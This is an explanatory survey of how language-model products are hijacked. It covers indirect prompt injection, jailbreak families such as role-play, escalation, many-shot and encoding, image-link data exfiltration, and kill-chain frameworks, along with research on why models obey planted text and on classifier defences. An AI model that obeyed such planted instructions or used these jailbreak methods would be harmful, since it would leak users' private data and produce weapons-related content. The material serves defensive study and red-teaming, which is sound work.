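# Hijacking a language model: bypassing safety filters, producing prohibited content and leaking context data

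## What hijacking a language model means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies build such models into chatbots, email assistants, search engines and coding tools. The text these products feed to the model comes from the developer, the user, and whoever wrote the web pages, emails and files that the product fetches. An attacker hijacks the product when text they typed or planted starts to control what the model writes or does. The model may then produce material its developer trained it to refuse, or it may pass a user's private data to a stranger.

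*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem's usual name, prompt injection, to September 2022, when the software developer Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Early examples did little more than change a chatbot's reply. By July 2025, Microsoft (2025) counted injection through planted content among the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

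### What the model reads

In a company's internal assistant, the developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions about what the assistant is for and what to avoid. When a user types a question, software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant may also have tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out, for example by searching a mailbox or opening a web address. The software then returns the result as more text. An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of such calls. The interface, usually a web page, turns formatting codes in the answer into headings, links and images.

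All of this text goes into the context window, which is everything the model reads at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, counts the system prompt, every message, tool results, images, documents and tool descriptions toward the window. Several current models have a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to hold a long conversation, a good part of someone's mailbox and a stranger's web page together.

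Developers send the model a list of messages, each labeled as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used library of open models, software converts this list into a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each speaker's part begins. These markers are a convention that a model learns in training, and they can differ even between chat models built from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B.

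The model receives the developer's rules and a stranger's web page through the same channel. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes many of the security problems in LLM applications to this flaw and compares it to the one behind SQL injection. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay for general readers that shares its title with their paper, and claim that a planted instruction carries the same authority as a system command. This is slightly overstated, because developers train models to rank instructions by source and the training has some effect, though no mechanism guarantees the ranking. There are several competing explanations for why models follow planted text as often as they do.

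Not every influence on a model's answer is an attack, because developers put documents into the context window to shape that answer. Microsoft therefore reserves the word "vulnerability" for cases with a security effect, such as data leaving the system or an action the user never intended.

### Injection, jailbreaks and who gets hurt

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that the model will read for another user, such as a web page, an email, a shared file or the result of a tool call. The planted text, called the payload, can be white lettering on a white background or non-printing characters, though Microsoft points out that a plain text file also works. An indirect attacker does not need an account on the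 target application, only the ability to change something it reads, and one poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant fetches it.

The hijack is the stage of an attack when attacker-supplied text controls the model's output or actions. Some sources use the term more loosely. For example, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* uses "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection as a whole.

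A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse or set up filters to block. Sources use the term inconsistently. Ho's Microsoft feature article, *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, uses "jailbreak" for direct attacks in general. NIST treats jailbreaking as one kind of direct attack, alongside others such as extracting the system prompt and misusing the application's tools, but also lists it among the techniques that an indirect payload can use. Willison has insisted since a March 2024 post that jailbreaking and prompt injection are separate problems, because developers who think prompt injection means coaxing a chatbot into an embarrassing answer tend to conclude that it is the model vendor's problem and leave their own users exposed.

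He has a good case, because the two attacks harm different people. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker and wants the prohibited content. The harm comes from that content and what someone does with it, and the context window doesn't have to contain anything secret. In a data leak through indirect injection, the user is the victim, who asked an ordinary question and whose assistant then followed someone else's instructions. A defence against one attack may not stop the other. For example, a filter that looks for weapons instructions would not stop an assistant from sending a summary of the user's mail to the wrong address.

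Some attacks don't fit this division. A user may try to make an assistant reveal its system prompt, or recite database rows that it should only summarise. In this kind of leak, the user is the attacker, the operator is the victim, and the data appears directly in the answer.

An indirect attacker does not see the model's answer, so they need an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which data the model can read reaches the attacker. Microsoft describes four. The model can write an image tag whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the data, which the browser sends when it requests the image. A clickable link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. A tool can send the data out directly, for instance by writing it to a public code repository. The fourth channel is a covert signal. If the attacker can observe whether the assistant called a certain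 tool, each observation reveals one bit.

### NVIDIA's kill chain

Security teams have long used the "kill chain", a model that divides an intrusion into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, from September 2025, adapts the model to attacks on AI applications and divides them into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact.

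During recon, the attacker maps how outside text can reach the model, which tools and software libraries the application uses, what it remembers, and where its filters are. Attackers learn much of this by probing the system and observing the errors. In the poison stage, the attacker puts malicious input where the model will process it. Direct injection usually affects only the attacker's own session, though it is useful for experiments. Indirect injection can affect many more users because their sessions take in the text. NVIDIA also includes tampering with training data and doctored images in this stage, but planted text is the most common method.

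By the time the hijack begins, then, the attacker has two things in hand. Recon has supplied a design: a way in, a way out, and some idea of which filters the payload must survive. Poisoning has supplied a position, a payload lying where the application will fetch it without further help. The hijack starts when the model reads the payload and its output turns to the attacker's purpose. NVIDIA lists four common patterns:

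- **Attacker-controlled tool use.** The model calls a particular tool with parameters that the attacker chose.
- **Data exfiltration.** The model encodes sensitive data from its context window into its output, for example in a web address, in styling code or in a file it writes.
- **Misinformation.** The model gives the user false or misleading answers.
- **Context-specific payloads.** The malicious behaviour appears only for certain users or in certain situations.

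The last item is more a trigger than an outcome, and an attacker could combine it with any of the others. The list does not include prohibited content. NVIDIA's framework concerns applications that attackers turn against their users or owners, so a jailbreak by a curious user fits it poorly.

Persistence means that the attacker's influence lasts beyond one answer. The payload may remain in the conversation history, in notes the assistant saves about a user, in a shared database or in an agent's own plan. Impact occurs when downstream software acts on the output by approving a payment, changing a file, sending a message or transmitting data. For agents, NVIDIA adds a loop called "iterate/pivot", in which a hijacked agent poisons more sources, adopts new goals, or fetches new instructions from the attacker at every round.

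### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues published a rival scheme in January 2026. They think the comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, because SQL injection mostly stays inside a database, while an injected prompt can use whatever permissions and tools the application has. They call such prompts "promptware", a kind of malware, and divide an attack into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective.

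Initial access is the injection itself, and it ends once the payload is in the context window. Jailbreaking comes next, as privilege escalation, which in conventional computing means moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's. A model has no accounts, so Brodt and colleagues redefine privilege as the model's willingness to use abilities that its training or system prompt restricts. Unlike NVIDIA's scheme, theirs makes jailbreaking a step in an attack on someone else. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that this step is not always necessary, because a payload may succeed on injection alone if it requests something the model would do anyway. Much data theft consists of such requests, such as finding a message, summarising it or showing an image.

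Reconnaissance also comes later in the promptware chain than in NVIDIA's, where the attacker studies the application before planting anything. In the promptware chain, the payload arrives first and then gets the model to list the files, tools and other agents it can reach. This suits an attacker who plants text on a public website without knowing which assistants will read it. The stage is optional and has been rare so far, and the first clear case dates from August 2024. Command and control, in which the hijacked application keeps fetching new instructions from the internet, is also optional and depends on persistence. Lateral movement is the spread to other agents, users or devices, as when an email assistant copies the payload into the messages it drafts.

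The paper sorts 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by these stages and finds at least 21 that pass through four or more. Attacks from 2023 covered two or three. The trend toward longer attacks is believable, since assistants gained memory and tools over the same years. But the set consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so it shows what is possible, not how often it happens. The privilege escalation column is also broad, covering everything from role-playing jailbreaks to automatic tool use, so an attack can easily be counted as having an extra stage.

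### A forum post that carries documents out

NVIDIA applies its own chain to an assistant that answers questions from a document database. The example is illustrative, so it has no attack success rate, but the assistant's parts are common. An embedding model turns passages into lists of numbers so that software can find text with a similar meaning, a reranking model sorts the results, and a language model writes the answer.

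The attacker starts by reading the documentation, which suggests that the database holds valuable information behind access control. Testing then shows that the application also collects comments from a developer forum, where the attacker can post. The web page that displays answers accepts styling changes inside them, which could let the attacker extract data. The application also doesn't remove a class of characters that are invisible on screen but that the model still processes.

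The attacker writes a forum post with a payload in invisible characters. The payload is an instruction for the model to put documents into Markdown, the formatting code that many chat interfaces turn into links and images. A routine import job copies the post into the database. Anyone can write to the forum, but no control screens or cleans its text before import.

When a different user later asks about the same topic, the search returns the post along with related internal documents, and the application puts everything into one context window. The model follows the payload and encodes the documents into its answer. The attacker doesn't have to break the database's access control, because the application reads the documents. Microsoft notes that indirect injection relies on an application working with its user's permissions. The attack succeeds because the application doesn't keep the forum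 text separate from the internal documents. If it handled them in two separate model calls, the hijacked call would have no internal documents to encode.

When the victim's browser displays the answer, the Markdown triggers a request that sends the documents to the attacker's server. The attack is zero-click because the victim only used the assistant normally. Two further controls could still have stopped it: a filter that removes web addresses from the model's answers, and a content security policy, which limits the sites a web page may contact. The post stays in the database, so the next question on the topic can trigger the attack again without further effort from the attacker.

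The weaknesses in this example occur in real systems. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's AI systems before release to find weaknesses, reported in October 2025 that it often finds document databases that too many people can write to. If a user's email feeds the database, anyone who emails that user can add to it. The team also still finds interfaces that load images from any address the model writes, more than two years after the security researcher Johann Rehberger published the technique. The example only partly fits the promptware scheme. It includes initial access, persistence and an objective, but NVIDIA describes no step in which the attacker overcomes a refusal.

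### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a shorter test for data theft. An assistant is vulnerable when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. The forum-post example meets all three conditions. The internal documents are the private data, the forum supplies the untrusted content, and the victim's browser provides the outside communication. This last condition is easier to miss because the assistant has no tool for sending email or opening web pages, so a developer who checked only its tools would wrongly judge the application safe. Willison counts images and links as communication, so the test works as long as whoever applies it checks the interface as well as the tools.

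This theft fails if any one condition is missing. Without forum posts, there is no payload. Without internal documents in the same context window, the attacker gets only public text. If the browser cannot contact unknown servers, only the victim sees the answer containing the encoded documents. But even without the private data or the channel, the payload could still hijack the model and give the user false answers. The test is even less useful for jailbreaks, which need neither private data nor a channel out, only a user who wants the content and a model that produces it.

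It also tests what could happen and does not estimate how often a given payload will work. Willison acknowledges that models do not behave the same way every time. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination altogether, which is hard because most of an assistant's usefulness comes from reading private data and outside content. Vendors have usually blocked the channel for sending data out instead, but that work is unfinished. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, lists missing limits on outbound network traffic among the failures its red team keeps finding.

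## Theories of why models obey planted text

The most widely held explanation is that a model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. The model therefore has to infer which passages to act on from cues such as wording and position, and an attacker who writes a passage controls many of those cues.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first stated this account in full in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application retrieves text from elsewhere, processing that text is much like running a stranger's code. They built test applications on GPT-4 with mock tools for search, email and memory, and they hid payloads in local web pages that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, could read.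 The payloads steered both the test applications and Bing Chat. Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed similar text inside a web page, apparently because its filter covered the chat box and not the retrieved content. Many payloads worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes. The paper's evidence is a set of demonstrations, with no measured success rates.

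### Why the comparison with SQL misleads

Parameterised queries are a proper fix for SQL injection because they keep the database command separate from the text a visitor types. The database treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because SQL injection has a fix that prompt injection lacks. A database handles commands and values differently, so developers can keep them apart, but a model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train the model to favour instructions over data, or mark which passages are data, but neither method builds the distinction into the way the model processes text.

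David C prefers an older comparison, the "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so its developers can reduce the risk and should expect some to remain. They should assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can call, and if the application can't tolerate that, it may be a poor use for a model. David C still thinks generative AI could follow the path of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when databases already sat behind many websites whose developers had not protected them.

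*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies another difference. An SQL attacker has to reproduce the database's punctuation exactly, because the software that parses commands is strict. A model interprets punctuation approximately, so a forged boundary can work even after software has altered its characters to prevent this. The model can then treat planted data as trusted.

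### Labels and style inside the model

Developers label each part of the context window by source. If models relied on those labels, it would matter much less that they receive all the text as a single sequence. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on the labels.

Ye and colleagues took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five labels: system, user, tool result, the model's private reasoning, and its answer. They then trained a simple detector to recover the label from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Because the passages were identical, the detector could learn only what the labels changed. They then ran the detector on 200 real conversations in each of four open models. When they gave user-written text a tool label, the detector still assigned it an average probability of 76–88%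 of being user text, and never more than 20% of being a tool result. The models internally represented text that sounded like a user's as user text, whatever its label.

This internal confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues planted the same command, to send out a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the surrounding text. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% when the command least resembled user text internally to 70% when it most resembled it. Tokens also resembled system text less internally the further they were from the start of the context window, and inserting genuine system labels did not change this. That may be why instructions near the end of a long system prompt have less effect.

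This is the best direct evidence for the one-sequence account, because the command stayed the same and the measurement came before the model wrote anything. But it covers only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, since the method needs access to a model's internals. Confusion about sources also can't fully explain the results, because in a separate test a simple fake user command on a web page succeeded in no more than 2% of attempts against most models. Ye and colleagues think those models had memorised familiar attack patterns in training, which would explain why less familiar attacks worked better. That is plausible, but their experiments measure role confusion much more directly than memorisation.

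### Why refusals give way

Confusion about sources explains why a model acts on a stranger's request. It does not fully explain jailbreaks, because they involve requests that the developer trained the model to refuse no matter who makes them.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two theories in *Jailbroken*. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a request that puts the first two aims in conflict with the third. For example, the request may include a harmless-looking instruction to begin the answer with words that a refusal would rarely follow in ordinary writing. Training rewards the model for following that instruction, and the most plausible continuation is then the prohibited answer. When Wei and colleagues substituted a neutral opening, GPT-4 no longer produced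 the prohibited content.

The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a far narrower range of text than the model learned from beforehand. The model can therefore read and write in forms, such as unusual encodings, for which it has seen few or no examples of refusal. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and attacks based on these two explanations succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tried, including all 32 adapted from the developers' own safety testing. They counted any on-topic reply as a success, even an inaccurate one.

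Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually. Wei and colleagues also argued that scale alone would not help, because a larger model still has conflicting objectives and has more abilities for safety training to cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model, since a weaker filter may miss a message that the model can read.

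Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that much of a model's refusal behaviour depends on the first few words of its answer. Versions of Llama-2 and Gemma without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful instructions, respectively. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with a standard refusal phrase, the rates fell to as low as 2.1% and 1.0%. These models already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could get most of its effect by making that opening likely.

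In a token-by-token comparison, safety-trained models differed from models without safety training mainly at the start of an answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

Ordinary training methods make it likely that a model will learn to refuse only at the start of an answer. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, and they don't naturally write answers that start to comply and then stop. Later, when developers reward or penalise the model's own answers, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never penalised for what it writes after one.

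Developers can change the training, though. Qi and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and the resulting model resisted several common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from a different method. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harmfulness grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, but appears mainly when software inserts the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A safeguard could check for the signal at those tokens.

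Deeper refusals would help less against data theft, where the payload often requests nothing that a model would refuse.

### Two impossibility results

Even much better training might leave a gap. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare without removing it. They score sentences for a behaviour such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

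P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. The proof assumes that the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two components remain distinguishable, meaning that each sentence typical of P₋ is more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by an average of more than β on a logarithmic scale.

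The attacker's prompt is a run of such sentences. Each is statistical evidence that the text comes from the bad component, and the model, which continues text in keeping with what came before, shifts weight towards that component. The shift multiplies with every sentence, so a small α doesn't protect the model for long. The number of sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin, is:

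(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

For models in the LLaMA family, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. At the low end of both ranges, with ε set to 0.1, a component with a starting weight of about one in 66 million would take over after four or five sentences. If its starting weight were a thousand times smaller, this would take fewer than two more sentences. A protective system prompt also provides only limited protection, because an attacker can overcome it with a prompt whose length grows in proportion to that of the system prompt.

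The theorem's weak point is its assumption that a model is a mixture of two components. Nobody can extract these components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. The original model drifted towards the copy's behaviour at about the predicted rate, but the experiments tested traits such as agreeableness, not weapons instructions. The theorem does not cover behaviours that training removes completely or those whose prompts would not fit in the context window, though a window of a million tokens leaves plenty of room.

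A developer might instead accept an imperfect model and filter its output. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge what an output means. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a forbidden way. A filter would have to do this to recognise all malicious code. The theorem strictly concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so the paper adds a proof for outputs of limited length.

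That proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that forbidden text remains forbidden in coded form if the recipient can decode it. A user could then create a code by pairing texts the filter forbids with texts it permits, so that a soup recipe stands for instructions to make a weapon. A filter that checks only the recipe cannot rule this out. It would have to forbid every text to guarantee that no forbidden content gets through, and anything less strict would be no better than permitting everything.

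A user can also get around a filter by requesting harmless-looking parts in separate conversations and assembling them afterwards, because the filter sees only one part at a time. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user must know how the parts fit together, which is not always realistic. They also note that models make mistakes when applying codes, although tools for running programs reduce this problem. Their strict proof doesn't cover filters that read the prompt along with the output, or safeguards that inspect the model's internal state.

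Neither result predicts how often attacks on a particular product will succeed. Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt exists, but the success rate also depends on how attackers search for it, how many attempts they get and what other controls are in place. The proof about filters applies equally to a filter that misses half of all harmful answers and one that misses one in a thousand, although the difference would matter a great deal to an operator.

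*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs models for which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient filter can tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones. This is a reason not to rely on filters alone, but because the models were built for the proof, it doesn't show that any filter now in use will fail.

### Whether the problem can be solved

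OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), a post about the company's browser agent, calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. OpenAI trains a model to attack the agent, then retrains the agent against the attacks that work, to make attacks harder and more expensive. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. The comparison does overlook an important difference, since developers can redesign a model and the software around it but not the people whom scammers target.

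*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that, like current ones, represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The paper compares the problem to buffer overflows, memory errors that programmers contained through decades of layered defences and, eventually, safer programming languages. It recommends building separate channels for instructions and data into the models themselves.

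Separate channels would not settle every case. Suppose an email tells an assistant that a supplier has changed its bank account. The message may be genuine or fraudulent, and if the assistant can't check, following any fixed rule will sometimes lead it to pay a thief or reject a real change. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes this argument in general form. Its theorem doesn't establish that such cases must always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify, and a call to the supplier might be enough.

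The main reply to the pessimists is that a system can be secure even if its model is not. David C recommends fixed software limits on what the system can do, and repeats a rule from an online discussion involving Willison: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes passing untrusted information to the privileged agent only as numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list, which cannot carry an attacker's own instructions.

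*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an agent meets the paper's definition of security, however its model behaves, if software permanently withdraws the tools an injection could misuse as soon as the model first reads untrusted text. The proof-checking program Isabelle verified every step. The guarantee covers only injections that trigger a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. It excludes tools whose replies depend on the call, which seems to rule out an ordinary search tool. It also excludes models that decide when to obey by inspecting a secret.

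The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's model in 129 browser test scenarios, but only with two added safeguards outside the model. One scans incoming text, and the other blocks dangerous actions.

Outside controls can make an assistant less useful, because it can help only if what it reads affects what it does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) expects that separating instructions from data would stop many injections, much as computers prevent attacks by refusing to run code from memory that programs can write to. It also notes that when a model acts on data, its output must reflect that data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of a tool call that the user wanted. An agent can ignore every planted instruction and still copy a false value from an attacker's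 text into that call.

The reply is also much stronger for data theft, where software can close the exfiltration channel, than for jailbreaks, where the answer itself is the harmful material. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing from conventional security by controlling who may use a system and monitoring what they do with it.

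## Experiments on producing prohibited content

A user who wants prohibited content from a well-defended chat service has to get past up to four layers of defense. Refusal training changes the model itself, but research on the opening words of answers suggests that it often affects little beyond those words. An input classifier is a separate model that reads the user's message and can block it before the main model replies. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Account monitoring covers a user's activity over time, so the company can investigate or ban someone who repeatedly triggers the classifiers.

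The layers differ greatly in strength. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a random tenth of the queries from a red-team exercise against several versions of one system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low probably because the attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the filters that even a model with no safety training gave answers containing little of use.

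### Scoring an answer

A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless because it is vague, gets the chemistry wrong or answers a softened version of the question. The success rate that Wei and colleagues reported counts inaccurate replies as successes, so it measures how often the models failed to refuse, not how much an attacker would have learned.

Sharma and colleagues used a stricter method. They asked a "helpful-only" model, which its developer had not trained to refuse, each forbidden question, and had a language model turn the answers into a checklist of details. A grading model then checked how many of those details the attacker had obtained. In the red-team exercise, an answer counted as harmful if its score was at least half the average for the helpful-only model's answers.

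Disguising a request also tends to make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a skilled attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

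Graders can also miss harmful answers. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, manually reviewed a sample of confirmed jailbreaks. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, then gave the harmful content anyway. A grader who read only the first few lines would have marked these answers as safe.

The best-scoring attackers in the exercise by Sharma and colleagues mostly exploited weaknesses in the checklist grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that earned points because of their length.

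Studies of classifiers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of the harmful questions in a field. They use this standard because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them. Other studies report the share of individual requests for which an attack succeeds. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

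### The attack families

Optimised suffixes are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used the gradients of open models to find strings of characters that made a model likely to begin by agreeing when they were added to a harmful request. The strings exploited the fact that refusals depend on an answer's first words, and some also worked on closed models. Sharma and colleagues include this method among those their output classifier counters, since the answer is still recognisably harmful however strange the prompt.

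Reframing and role-play present a harmful request as having an innocent purpose, such as fiction, staff training or safety research. The model has to assess the request using the stated context, which it usually can't verify.

In gradual escalation, the attacker spreads the request over many turns, each a small step beyond the last. A filter that reads one message at a time may never see a clear violation. Newer models are better at following the whole conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a simulated user who asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one by one. Mythos 5 declined the later parts because of what the earlier ones had already assembled. (The two products are the same model, but Fable 5, the public one, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity.)

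Repeated sampling exploits the randomness in how a model picks its words. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack with a 1% success rate would then have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. In practice some questions are much harder than others, so the gain is usually smaller.

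An attacker can also fill the context window with many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Models learn patterns from examples in their context, and enough examples can outweigh refusal training, much as the theorem by Wolf and colleagues predicts.

Splitting and encoding exploit a model's ability to interpret text that a filter does not recognise. The attacker scatters a request through harmless text, which the model reassembles, or asks for an encoded answer. Attackers often combine these techniques with role-play or another method, and many now use a second language model to combine them.

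### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained their classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with obtaining controlled chemicals. A helpful-only model wrote questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team expanded this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. To limit false alarms, they added harmless queries from contractors. When a new danger appears, the team can edit the list and generate new training data.

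At every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Training gradually shifts from scoring the classifier on its current estimate at each token to scoring it on its highest estimate so far, because in use a single high estimate is enough to stop the answer. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since the output classifier might not be able to read a coded answer.

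The team first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to a bug bounty, and 183 actively participated. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer all ten. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

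None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the helpful-only model's answers. Nine answered more than six questions at that standard. When the team required full detail, no report answered more than five. One apparent success came from an error in the surrounding code, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which no company could accept in a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons, with better-calibrated thresholds and a longer list of permitted content. Anthropic's post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports results on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from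 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

Those figures apply to a narrow subject. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic. Some of the 10,000 prompts targeted classifiers, but all were fixed in advance, so they provide weaker evidence than tests by people who change tactics after each failure.

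In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demo of its classifiers and challenged participants to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The classifiers had made a universal jailbreak hard to find, but participants still found one within a week. The successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and swapping dangerous words for harmless ones.

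### The 2026 successor

The older design has an input classifier that reads the question and an output classifier that reads only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that attackers could exploit this separation. A harmful question scattered through a long harmless text could pass the input classifier, and an answer in metaphor or code could pass the output classifier because its meaning depended on the question.

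They solved this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It needed 50% more compute than the older pair, so they added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic first and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

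The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a linear detector that reads the guarded model's activations. The model has already computed these, so the detector adds almost no computation. Training it is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, while the detector has to judge every token. An exchange that turns harmful may begin harmlessly, so ordinary training would push the detector to flag harm too early. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens where the detector was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score would not block an answer.

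When the detector flags an exchange, a separate classifier examines it, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × detector score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the parts make different mistakes. In a month of live traffic, the detector forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers try to make each version answer eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

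| Design | Running cost, compared with the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
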